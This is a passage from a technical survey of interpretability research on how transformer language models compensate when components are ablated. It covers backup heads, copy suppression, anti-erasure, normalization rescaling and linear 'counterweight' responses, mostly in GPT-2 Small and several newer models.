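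Redundancy can involve more than two components. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) studied small transformers on two algorithmic tasks, reversing and sorting sequences. A group of early components looked unimportant when removed one at a time, but removing them together did 14 times as much damage as expected from the single removals. Testing every combination would expose such groups, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components.

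Gong and colleagues avoid this by starting from heads already known to matter. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the known heads removed:

score = effect of removing the head when the known heads are gone − effect of removing it when they are present

The effect is the variance of the resulting logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token, so the method doesn't require knowing the correct answer. GPT-2 Small requires 283 passes over the test prompts, about six seconds on a single GPU. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes six minutes.

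Without the subtraction, using only the second measurement, the chance of ranking a known backup above another head fell from 94% to 76%, because heads that were important all along also scored highly. The best standard score taken from the intact model reached 67%. Even with the subtraction, only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads, and six were in the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead put all eight in the top 20.

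The list of eight backup heads is an imperfect reference. Gong and colleagues made another list without removing any heads, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and copy it, but weakly. Of the five they found, three were known backups and two, L11H1 and L11H6, were new. As a group, the five contributed more to self-repair than comparable heads did. Another method that needs no ablation, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers in the intact model, reached 93%. Gong and colleagues' proof that a backup can be undetectable doesn't rule out these methods, because it applies to perfectly dormant heads measured one at a time. Real backups are partly active, and comparing heads with one another uses more information.

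It is less clear how well the method works elsewhere. GPT-2 Small's name task is the only case with a list of documented backups, so Gong and colleagues tested eight other models by removing four induction heads together with ten heads the method selected. Averaged over model families, this did 6.7 times as much damage as removing the same four with ten random heads. When a gradient-based score from the intact model selected the ten heads instead, the average was 6.9, even though that score had done poorly at finding the name-task backups. The test therefore shows that the method selects important heads, but doesn't establish that it finds backups other methods would miss.

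### Deleting and swapping whole layers

If later components can often finish a task that earlier ones left undone, a model should also keep working after losing a whole layer. Lad and colleagues tested this by skipping single layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapping two neighbouring layers. Without any retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Removing middle layers did the least damage, removing the last layers did more, and removing the first was catastrophic in every model.

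*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) similarly reports that deleting any layer except the first hardly worsened predictions. It links this to a 2016 finding that image-recognition networks with skip connections, the counterpart of the residual stream, still worked after layers were deleted, even if no layers had been dropped during training, while networks without skip connections did not. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern on the name task. GPT-2 Small could still do the task when they removed any single MLP except the first, but failed when they removed all the MLPs after the first.

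Lad and colleagues explain the first layer's importance by treating it as an extension of the embedding, which turns raw tokens into the form that the rest of the network uses. Without it, later layers lack the information needed to compensate. For the other layers, Lad and colleagues suggest that the residual stream lets training build many short paths through the network that contribute to the same prediction, so the network can tolerate losing one of these paths.

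That explanation requires only redundancy, and the removed layer may also have contributed little on that text. The accuracy figures compare only final outputs, so they cannot distinguish these cases from self-repair. McGrath and colleagues provide better evidence for repair because they recorded each later layer's contribution before and after ablating a layer.

Lad and colleagues found that swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than removing the earlier one, so a layer can still do useful work when the stream already contains the next layer's output. Iterative inference predicts this, since each layer should be able to improve whatever guess it receives. But swapping two neighbouring layers could also do little harm if they do unrelated jobs, in which case neither would be compensating for the other.

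## Released cancellation and rescaling by normalization

A logit can also stay close to its original value after an ablation when no other component takes over the removed component's function. A later component may have been cancelling part of the removed output, and this cancellation stops when the output is gone. Or the final normalization may divide the residual stream by a smaller number than before, which enlarges every remaining contribution.

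### Anti-erasure

Suppose component P adds x to a token's logit, and a later component N, responding to P's output, subtracts 0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. Deleting P removes its direct effect of x, but N's subtraction disappears too, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The formula for self-repair gives −0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda, who use this example, call N's subtraction "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure".

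This only happens if N's output depends on P's. If an earlier component activates both separately, deleting P leaves N's subtraction in place, and the logit falls by the full x.

When a backup head takes over, a small total effect understates how much the intact model relied on the removed head. In the anti-erasure example, P and its canceller together never added more than 0.3x, so the total effect is a fair measure of P's net contribution to the output, and the direct effect of x overstates it.

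### Copy suppression

The best-documented case of erasure is L10H7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 Small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that it suppresses almost every kind of word, not only names. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

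McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that attention head L10H7 improved most. In 80% of the sample, one of the model's top ten predicted tokens had already appeared in the text, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

The head's weights account for both what it writes and where it attends. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to a single token, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of them, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". To test where the head attends, they gave it an input containing only the direction that raises one token's logit, as if the model were predicting only that token. In 95.7% of cases, the token that best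 matched this input was the predicted token itself. L10H7 therefore attends to whatever token the model is predicting, provided that token occurs earlier in the text.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this covers, they kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' own logits. They replaced everything else with averages. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect when measured by how far it shifted the predicted probabilities, and 45% when measured by the absolute change in the model's prediction error. The same procedure preserved more than half the effect of many other late heads, so a high score doesn't by itself identify a copy-suppression head.

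On the indirect object task, the name movers predict the right name, and L10H7 and the other negative head, L11H10, partly cancel that prediction. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured the increase in each later head's contribution to the gap between the names. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total increase. The proportion seems similar in the larger GPT-2 XL, where such heads accounted for about a third of the repair that Gupta and colleagues measured.

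A further test confirmed that the name movers control the negative heads. McDougall and colleagues changed only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers, replacing it with the name movers' outputs on a text with unrelated names. The negative heads normally attend more to the right name than to the wrong one. After the change, the difference in attention was 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

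Much of the remaining repair came from backup heads, whose response is the reverse of copy suppression:

| Type of head | When the name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to the name | When the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit | Attends less, so suppresses less |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its logit | Attends more, so copies more |

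Both responses raise the right name's logit after the ablation, but the heads seem to respond to different signals. McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that raises the right name's logit from the name movers' output and passed the rest to the later heads. Most backup heads behaved much as before, so whatever normally suppresses them must lie elsewhere in that output. This narrows the search for Rushing and Nanda's "task done" signal. The removed direction does affect the negative heads, but other parts of the name movers' output affect them too. For L10H7's attention, the rest of the output was slightly more important.

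The negative heads also compensate for each other. When L10H7 suppresses a token, the model predicts it less strongly, so L11H10 suppresses it less. Removing L10H7 therefore makes L11H10 suppress more, which looks like a backup taking over. L11H10 suppresses in proportion to the prediction it receives, both here and when the name movers are removed, so whether its response counts as a takeover or a release depends on which head the experimenter removes.

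Besides the copy suppression heads in GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker examples in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. They don't know why such heads form. One theory is that the heads restrain overconfidence, which is close to Wang and colleagues' suggestion that they hedge. L10H7 does make the model less confident, whereas most heads make it more confident. Another theory is that early layers learn to repeat words indiscriminately and the negative heads correct this. Under either theory, the heads would be useful on ordinary text, and self-repair would be a side effect.

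### Neurons that push down the leading token

MLPs perform erasure too. In the Chinchilla model, late MLPs suppressed the top-ranked token less after an ablation. McGrath and colleagues interpret this as erasure, with the MLPs counteracting the attention layer's output and doing so less once the ablation had reduced it.

McGrath and colleagues note that this complicates the common practice of interpreting a neuron by looking for the kind of text that activates it. An erasing neuron responds to what the model is about to predict, so the texts that activate it may have nothing obvious in common.

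Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons responsible for self-repair. They ablated L10H11 in Pythia-160M, a head just before the last MLP, and kept the 2% of tokens on which that MLP repaired most. For each token, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. On many tokens, this neuron had lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, as anti-erasure predicts. The MLP as a whole usually raised the correct token's logit, so its total contribution would not have shown that some of its neurons lowered it.

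A few neurons can do a large share of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated head L30H8 in Llama-7B and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. On over 40% of those tokens, the top neuron of the 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They picked the top neuron separately for each token.

The neurons involved vary with the text. For L10H11, Rushing and Nanda identified the ten neurons that repaired most on each token, and no neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. They observed informally that the same neurons often repair throughout one prompt, while different neurons repair on another. This would make sense if each neuron suppressed its own group of related tokens. Because the neurons vary, freezing a fixed handful of them cannot switch off this kind of repair.

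Rushing and Nanda estimate that an ablation hardly affects about 60% of the neurons in the last MLP. The other 40% change slightly, in both directions, and these changes largely cancel out. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that contributed most to self-repair, about a quarter of the layer, accounted for only around half of the total change.

Measuring a neuron's share of the repair can be misleading because neurons' contributions partly cancel. Suppose four neurons each recover 0.2 logits and 400 others each lose 0.001. The layer recovers 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 logits, so the top four neurons supply 200% of the repair. Not every repairing neuron is an eraser, either. In three of the four models that Rushing and Nanda examined, the top repairing neurons had typically opposed the correct token before the ablation, but in Llama-7B, on average, only the single top neuron had.

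### How rescaling changes a logit

Anti-erasure requires a later head or neuron to change. It can't explain the self-repair of last-layer heads in Pythia models, because only the final normalization comes after those heads.

Let z be the final residual stream and u the direction that raises the correct token's logit. Let S be the factor the normalization divides by, which is proportional to the length of z. In the intact model,

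logit = u · z / S

An ablation changes the head's output by Δc and the normalization factor to S′. If nothing else changes, the new logit is

u · (z + Δc) / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

where ΔDE = u · Δc / S is the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with the original factor. Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term is the change from rescaling the original logit. The second is the head's lost direct effect, slightly rescaled. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.29.

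Subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives the self-repair directly:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

Rescaling adds the rescaling percentage times the logit that would be left without it, 0.02 × 14.5 in the example. The head's own contribution hardly affects this amount. If the head had contributed only 0.1, rescaling would still have added about 0.3, so removing the head would have raised the logit by about 0.2, even though the head supported it. Rushing and Nanda saw this in Pythia-160M, where zero-ablating a last-layer head that had been helping sometimes raised the correct token's logit. This is also one reason the percentage of a head's effect that a model repairs varies so much from token to token.

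Rescaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it widens the gaps between them and makes the model more confident. It restores none of the information the removed head supplied. If the ablation leaves two names tied, they stay tied, and if it puts the wrong name ahead, rescaling increases that name's lead.

The formula also implies that rescaling matters less in experiments that measure the gap between two tokens' logits. A factor of 1.02 adds about 0.3 to a logit of 15, but only 0.06 to a gap of 3. In the TransformerLens demonstration, rescaling by 4% therefore accounted for about 0.1 of the 2.36 logits repaired.

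### Why ablation usually shrinks the stream

Rescaling repairs a logit only if S′ is smaller than S, meaning that the ablation shortens the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda attribute this shortening to components often writing in similar directions. When a head strongly predicts the right token, other components tend to write in the same direction, so the head's output is aligned with the rest of the stream, while a replacement output taken from an unrelated text probably is not.

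The geometry makes this precise. Let c be the head's output and q the rest of the stream. The squared length of the stream is

|q + c|² = |q|² + 2 q · c + |c|²

Zero ablation leaves only q, so the stream becomes shorter unless c points substantially against q. Resample ablation replaces c with another vector, c′, which adds some length back. Suppose q has length 10, c has length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.2. The squared length of the stream is then 100 + 4 + 1 = 105. Zero ablation reduces it to 100, so S/S′ = 1.025. Replacing c with a vector of length 1 at right angles to q reduces it only to 101, so S/S′ = 1.020.

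Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for head L11H2 in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. They chose this head because it shows the effect well.

| Ablation | Tokens on which S/S′ exceeded 1 |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

Zero ablation can have a much larger effect than the other two methods. For one last-layer head in the same model, it reduced the residual stream's norm by around 5%. But for one head in GPT-2 Small, all three methods changed the factor by similar amounts.

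### The 30% and 4.5% estimates

For a head in an earlier layer, self-repair combines rescaling with changes in later heads and MLPs. To separate them, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final normalization. On the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, rescaling compensated for around 30% of the head's direct effect, on average across many layers and several models.

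That number is rough, partly because Rushing and Nanda capped each token's percentage at 0 and 100. Capping at 0 raises the average because tokens on which rescaling made the loss worse count as zero. If rescaling added 60% of the head's effect on half the tokens and subtracted 60% on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the capped average would be 30%. Capping at 100 lowers the average, since on many tokens rescaling repaired more than the head's entire direct effect. Averaging also hides large differences between heads in the same layer.

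The paper also describes the 30% in two ways, as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of the self-repair, and the calculation supports the first. If self-repair restores 60% of a head's direct effect and rescaling alone restores 30%, rescaling accounts for half of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda advise treating the number as a sign that the mechanism exists and matters, not as a precise measurement.

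Ahmad and colleagues (2026) got a much smaller figure when they checked whether rescaling could explain the compensation they had found in newer models. They had changed the neurons that carry a model's true-or-false verdict and observed how later neurons' contributions changed. One neuron in Gemma 2 normally lowered the right verdict's lead by 1.42 logits on true statements, but raised it by 1.22 under their strongest intervention.

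If rescaling were the only change, every contribution would be multiplied by S/S′, which is always positive, so rescaling alone can't change a contribution's sign. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how much of the change in contribution rescaling could explain for one neuron in each of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, on true and false statements at two strengths. In six of the twelve cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change. In the other six, it explained at most 4.5% of the change.

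The interventions partly explain why this is so much lower than 30%. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with an unrelated one, which usually shortens the stream. Ahmad and colleagues pushed a neuron towards its value on the opposite statement, and then up to four times as far. If w is the neuron's output direction and k the size of the push,

|z + kw|² = |z|² + 2k z · w + k²|w|²

The middle term is negative when the push opposes the existing stream vector, so a small push shortens that vector. The last term grows with the square of k, so a large enough push lengthens it. At the strongest setting, on true statements, S/S′ fell to 0.93 in Gemma 2 and 0.89 in Qwen2.5. Normalization therefore shrank each contribution, so the later neurons' response was, if anything, larger than it appeared. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling matters for deletions but don't apply their figure to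 deletions.

The two estimates also measure different things. In Llama 3, the ratio reached 1.157 on true statements, well above the 1.02 in the worked example, but the neuron under study had contributed only −0.04 logits, so rescaling could change its contribution by less than 0.01. Rushing and Nanda's 30% includes the rescaling of the whole logit, which can be hundreds of times larger than the neuron's contribution. The 4.5% figure is therefore an upper limit on how much of a single neuron's apparent change is due to rescaling. We can infer little from it about how much of the final answer rescaling preserves, so the two figures are compatible.

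### Freezing the normalization factor

Researchers can prevent rescaling by running the ablated model with the normalization factors from the intact run. S′ then equals S, so the formula for a last-layer head reduces to Δlogit = ΔDE, and the head's self-repair disappears. For earlier heads, any remaining repair comes from later heads and MLPs.

Gong and colleagues used this control when they removed the name movers from GPT-2 Small. With the normalization factors frozen, the known backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their importance, so rescaling had not created the backup effect. Other heads no longer gained importance on average. The chance of ranking a known backup above another head rose from 94% to 98%, because rescaling had made unrelated heads appear to compensate.

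Freezing the normalization factors doesn't stop anti-erasure, because an MLP neuron that was counteracting the removed head still has less to counteract. Freezing only the final factor also leaves the earlier normalizations free to change, and every later layer receives the residual stream through one of them. Freezing them all removes this influence, but the result describes a model that nobody uses. A prediction of how well a pruned model will work has to leave the factors free, because they will change in the pruned model too.

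Freezing the normalization also affects what counts as a direct effect. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) define the true direct effect as the change in the logit when a component's output is removed from the final stream and the normalization is recalculated. In the worked example above, that is 0.21, whereas the frozen calculation gives 0.5. Rushing and Nanda call the difference of 0.29 self-repair by rescaling. Under Baroni and colleagues' definition, this difference is already part of the direct effect, so it would not count as self-repair.

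Baroni and colleagues found that, for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the average error of the frozen calculation was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). This figure involves no capping, but it measures something different from the 30% estimate. It covers all tokens, includes errors whether rescaling helped or hurt, and is based on removing outputs entirely, as in zero ablation.

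Baroni and colleagues also produced versions of GPT-2 in which rescaling cannot happen. They replaced the variable factor with a constant, one normalization step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. GPT-2 Small needed only 300 training steps. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.79 to 2.88 on one test set, while that of the much larger GPT-2 XL rose from 2.37 to 2.40. In these models, the frozen calculation of the direct effect has no error, and any self-repair has to come from later heads and MLPs. Comparing their self-repair with that of the original models would test rescaling more directly than subtraction does. Because fine-tuning may also have changed the heads and MLPs, the comparison would need the GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned for the same number of steps with normalization left in place.

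## Whether compensation is a reaction or a standing opposition

Backup heads and anti-erasure suggest two accounts of what an ablation does. In the reactive account, a component switches on when an earlier signal disappears. In the standing account, the component already counteracts that signal in the intact model, in proportion to the signal's strength, and the ablation only removes the signal.

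A single deletion can't show whether a later neuron reacts to the loss of an earlier signal or opposes that signal all along. Suppose the neuron contributes −1 to the right answer's logit before an ablation and 0 afterwards. If it opposes the signal in proportion, it should contribute −0.5 when the signal is at half strength. If it switches on only when the signal is nearly gone, it should still contribute −1 at half strength, because the −1 comes from some unrelated input. Both accounts give the same values at full strength and at zero, the only two strengths a deletion measures. Varying the signal's strength can distinguish them, because as the signal weakens, a proportional response rises in a straight line, while a switch stays flat until the signal is nearly gone and then rises.

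The answer also affects what to expect from steering. Artificially strengthening a signal should increase the opposition from a component that opposes it in proportion to its strength, but not from one that responds only to a loss of the signal.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that standing opposition is the single mechanism, and that ablation studies have mistaken it for a reaction.

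### The dose axis

The argument depends on measuring how much of a signal an intervention removes. Ahmad and colleagues take a pair of prompts, x and x′, such as a true statement and the same statement with a false ending. If a neuron's activation is a(x) on one and a(x′) on the other, its midpoint and contrast are

m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

Fixing the neuron at any value v then amounts to a dose of

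λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and −1 on the false one, so that m = 1 and, for the true statement, Δ = −4. An activation of 3 is then a dose of +1, and an activation of −1 is a dose of −1. Zero ablation sets v to 0, which is a dose of 2(1 − 0) / (−4) = −0.5. This moves the activation halfway from the neutral point to its value on the false statement, which partly inverts the neuron's signal. On the false statement, Δ is +4, so the same ablation is a dose of +0.5, which halves the signal. The neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, but neither ablation was a dose of 0.

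Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average if the reference texts contain both kinds of statement equally. But the formula divides by Δ, so a pair with a small contrast can receive a dose as large as 5.1 in the true-or-false data. Resample ablation from a balanced set of statements is about equally likely to draw a replacement of either kind. A replacement from the same kind of statement gives a dose near +1 and changes almost nothing, while one from the other kind gives a dose near −1 and inverts the signal. This variation in dose may explain some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair.

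### A nested intervention

The main experiments ask four instruction-tuned models whether a factual statement is true or false. The verdict margin is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified a core of one or two neurons that support the right verdict on both kinds of statement. They then measured later units, where a unit is a neuron or a single direction in the output of a head or MLP:

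1. Run the model on x with the core fixed at dose λ, and record the margin.
2. Run it on x′ with the core at the same dose, now calculated from the side of x′, and record the later unit's activation.
3. Run it on x again with the core at dose λ, but overwrite the later unit's activation with the one from step 2.
4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 1.

The unit supports the right verdict at that dose if the result, E, is positive, and opposes it if E is negative. E is a total effect because it includes downstream effects, whereas most studies of self-repair measure direct effects.

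The procedure changes two components in one run, which matters for this question. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider an upstream head with output a and a downstream head whose output b normally follows b = ma + c, where m and c are constants. Someone who changes one head at a time can't detect a term such as

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

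where a₀ is the upstream head's normal output. The left factor is zero whenever the upstream head is intact, and the right factor is zero whenever the downstream head responds freely. Two explanations that differ by this term fit every single change equally well, yet disagree about what happens when both heads change. Real models follow such a line only roughly. Even so, in 171 of 185 runs on three models, the corresponding term was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when Kadu and colleagues changed both sites.

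### The straight-line law

For doses between +1 and −1, Ahmad and colleagues propose

E(λ) = own + γλ

At dose 0 the core has the same value on both statements, so "own" is the unit's contribution from information that reaches it by other routes. The slope γ is how much the unit's contribution changes with the core's signal. They call a unit with a positive slope a relay and one with a negative slope a counterweight, since a counterweight's contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

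A clear example is a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral that promotes the token "false". On true statements, its own contribution and its slope are both about −0.40. The law therefore gives −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 with the core neutral and about 0 with the core inverted. The measured values were −0.77 in the intact model and +0.02 with the core inverted.

At doses below −1, the neuron starts to push towards the right verdict. It may still be opposing the core, as it did before, rather than taking over from it, because the core now pushes a true statement towards "false" and opposing it means pushing towards "true". The neuron's support for the right verdict levels off, reaching 1.49 at a dose of −5 and 1.44 at −7, where the line predicts 1.59 and 2.39.

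Half of this neuron's opposition in the intact model does not depend on the core. Ahmad and colleagues could calculate the core's share of a unit's contribution for 47 units, and the median share was 39%.

### Evidence from four models

By Ahmad and colleagues' measure, the core accounts for 52.7 to 56.6% of the models' total effect on the verdict. In Llama 3, replacing one neuron's value with its value from the partner statement reduced the margin, summed over both statements, from 7.78 to 3.67. That is a large effect for one neuron, but the swap inverts the signal as well as removing it. If the margin falls in proportion to the change in the signal, removing the signal alone would reduce the margin by about half as much, or 26 to 28% across the four models.

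Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran new tests at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance in the new results, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range. A unit that stayed flat and then jumped would not usually fit this well. The strongest counterweights also responded in the base versions of all four models, so instruction tuning did not create them.

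The weights partly predict which units respond most. For each unit, Ahmad and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the vector the core writes to the residual stream and the vectors through which the unit reads from the stream, then compared the result with those for 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation between this score and the size of the slope ranged from 0.55 in Llama 3 to 0.82 in Gemma 2. The score has no sign, so it can't be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates with a unit's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as with the slope.

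This result suggests that the coupling is a property of the trained network and not of the experiment. It does less to settle the dispute, because a model's weights don't change during an ablation, so a switch would also have to detect that the signal is missing through fixed weights. The shape of the response distinguishes the two accounts.

### The heads in GPT-2 Small

The name task in GPT-2 Small is a harder test, because the idea of backups came from the heads involved in it. Ahmad and colleagues used two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core, and paired each sentence with one in which the two names are swapped. They tested ten heads in layers 10 and 11, which the core can influence. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

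Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) independently checked most of these heads in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They replaced the outputs of all three name movers with outputs from sentences containing other names, then measured how much each remaining head's total effect on the gap between the names changed. The last column of the table gives their results where available. A positive number means the head became more helpful.

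| Head | Role | Slope γ | Follows the law | Change without name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes | +1.52 |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes | +0.60 |
| L10H2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes | +0.26 |
| L11H6 | Backup (not in the original eight) | −0.058 | Yes | – |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes | – |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No | – |
| L11H9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes | +0.07 |
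| L10H10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes | 0.02 at most, in size |
| L10H6 | Backup | −0.012 | No | +0.10 |
| L10H1 | Backup | −0.004 | No | 0.02 at most, in size |

Wang and colleagues identified eight backup heads. The two in layer 9 can't respond to the core. Four of the other six follow the law, while L10H1 and L10H6 show no reliable response. Ahmad and colleagues also label L11H6 a backup, although it is not one of the eight.

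The two experiments agree on the three most responsive heads. L10H7 has a slope seven times as steep as any other, and earlier work on copy suppression had already established that it opposes the name movers in the intact model. L11H2 also fits the standing-opposition account well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it lowered the gap by 0.36 with the name movers present and raised the gap by 0.24 without them.

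The evidence is weakest for the heads that most resemble name movers, L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10. L9H0 can't respond, two of the others have flat lines, and the slope of L10H10 is small. Removing the name movers also left the total effects of L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10 nearly unchanged. Yet in the TransformerLens demonstration, deleting L9H9 raised the direct contribution of L10H10 by about 0.8. Part of the explanation may be that a head can write more of the right name without increasing its total effect, if later heads cancel the increase. Earlier studies, which measured direct contributions, may therefore have overstated how much these heads repair.

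Changing the dose may also leave the signal that they respond to unchanged. It moves a head's output vector along the line between its outputs on the two sentences, so whatever those outputs have in common stays the same at every dose. L9H9 copies a name in both sentences, so a signal that a name has been copied would be part of what they have in common. The swap would then preserve this signal, while a deletion could remove it.

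McDougall and colleagues found that most backup heads respond to something in the name movers' output other than the direction that raises the correct name's logit. Rushing and Nanda's proposed "task done" signal would be one example. L10H1 could therefore have a flat line and still respond to a deletion.

L11H10 is the only head with a clearly curved response, which falls and then rises as the dose changes. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to L10H7, through which L11H10 receives much of the core's signal. When they added L10H7 to the core and swapped all three heads together, the response became nearly straight, and a line explained 97% of the variance, up from 41%. This is plausible because McDougall and colleagues had already found that one negative head responds to the other. But if researchers can enlarge the core whenever a unit doesn't fit, the law becomes hard to refute.

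### What a straight line leaves open

A straight-line relationship is evidence against a switch, but it doesn't establish opposition. The hypothetical backup head described earlier, which does whatever part of a task remains, adds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 logits when the main head is intact, at half strength and absent. Those values also lie on a straight line, even though the backup head never opposes the right answer.

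The definition of a counterweight has the same gap, because it requires only a negative slope. One of the 52 counterweights, a direction in an attention head in layer 22 of Mistral, has a slope of −0.08, but its own contribution is +0.30. It adds about 0.22 toward the right verdict in the intact model and more as the core's signal weakens, so "partly active backup" describes it better than "standing opposition".

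The linear law is also only approximate. A quadratic curve through the fitted points predicted the held-out doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error, measured relative to the experimental noise. The responses therefore bend, although allowing for the bend changes the typical slope by at most 2.5%. The held-out doses also lay between the fitted ones, so they tested whether the response is smooth more than whether it is straight. Each point is an average over several hundred pairs of statements, which would rise gradually even if a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair.

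Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose most strongly promoted or suppressed tokens include words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes that selection, not language models in general. They tested the four larger models on one task and measured at one token position. They also never raised the dose above +1, so the experiments don't show how counterweights respond when the core's signal is stronger than normal. They accept that their results don't rule out the possibility that a component with almost no coupling in the intact model switches on after an ablation.

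The slope may not be as fixed as the standing-opposition account implies. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's importance in two ways, by removing its output from a normal run and by inserting it into a run on a sentence with different names. For L9H9, removal lowered the gap by 0.29, while insertion raised it by 2.58. They call the difference of −2.28 an interaction, because the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

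Strictly proportional opposition would not produce this difference. If a head adds 3 and a counterweight always subtracts 2, removing the head lowers the total by 1 and inserting it raises the total by 1. But the opposition seems to be much weaker when L9H9's output is inserted into a different sentence. One likely reason is that L10H7 suppresses a name only if it already occurs in the text, and the other sentence contains different names. L10H7 also depends on earlier heads. Without the S-inhibition head L8H6, L10H7's harmful effect on the right answer fell from 1.25 to 0.62. A counterweight's slope can therefore be constant across doses on one kind of prompt but have a quite different value on another.

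The remaining heads do not all oppose the circuit either. Removing every head outside the 26-head circuit lowered the gap by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been removed. The outside heads therefore helped while the circuit was working and, once it was gone, worsened the loss instead of repairing it.

### Does standing opposition count as repair?

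Rushing and Nanda's formula counts standing opposition as self-repair because it includes any recovered part of the loss, whatever the mechanism. When the core was fully inverted, a single neuron in Gemma 2 restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. The strongest counterweight in Llama 3 restored only about 1% on true statements.

If "repair" means a mechanism whose purpose is to handle damage, a component that constantly opposes earlier ones isn't repair. It affects ordinary predictions even when nothing is ablated, and that effect could be why training produced it. This would help explain why models devote parameters to compensating for ablations that never happen in normal use. The question remains open for backup heads, since a head that supports the correct name slightly in the intact model and more strongly after an ablation is already active beforehand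 but doesn't oppose the answer.

Opposition is common in intact models. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions for and against the predicted token in 18 models. The contributions against it came to a median of seven times the net total. At that ratio, a net contribution of 10 logits is made up of about 80 in favour and 70 against.

However, most of this opposition might not come from counterweights. A unit that always subtracts the same amount has a slope of zero, so ablating other components doesn't change how much it subtracts. In a model of GPT-2 Small's size that Oskin trained, removing the components that contributed most to the predicted token's logit lowered it by only 42 to 50% of their combined contribution. Other components had therefore responded, but the figures don't show whether these were the ones that had been opposing the token.

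Oskin also looked for circuits that suppress a rival token and found none. Oskin attributes the opposing contributions mostly to layers carrying information forward and keeping the residual stream organized. About three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the stream it receives, regardless of which token the model is about to predict. If that function partly reverses some directions, the layer as a whole would oppose earlier signals in proportion to their strength, without any head or neuron specialized for this.

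## How an added vector changes from layer to layer

Ablation removes something the model has written, while steering adds something it has not. To follow an added vector, compare two runs on the same text, one clean and one that receives an extra vector αv after some layer. Let h be the residual stream in the clean run and δ the difference between the two streams, so that δ starts out as αv. If F is what the next layer adds to the stream, then

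new δ = δ + F(h + δ) − F(h)

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) uses the same recursion and gathers all the later layers' outputs into one term. If a layer's output is the same in both runs, δ passes through that layer unchanged. A layer shrinks δ only if steering changes its output in a direction that opposes δ.

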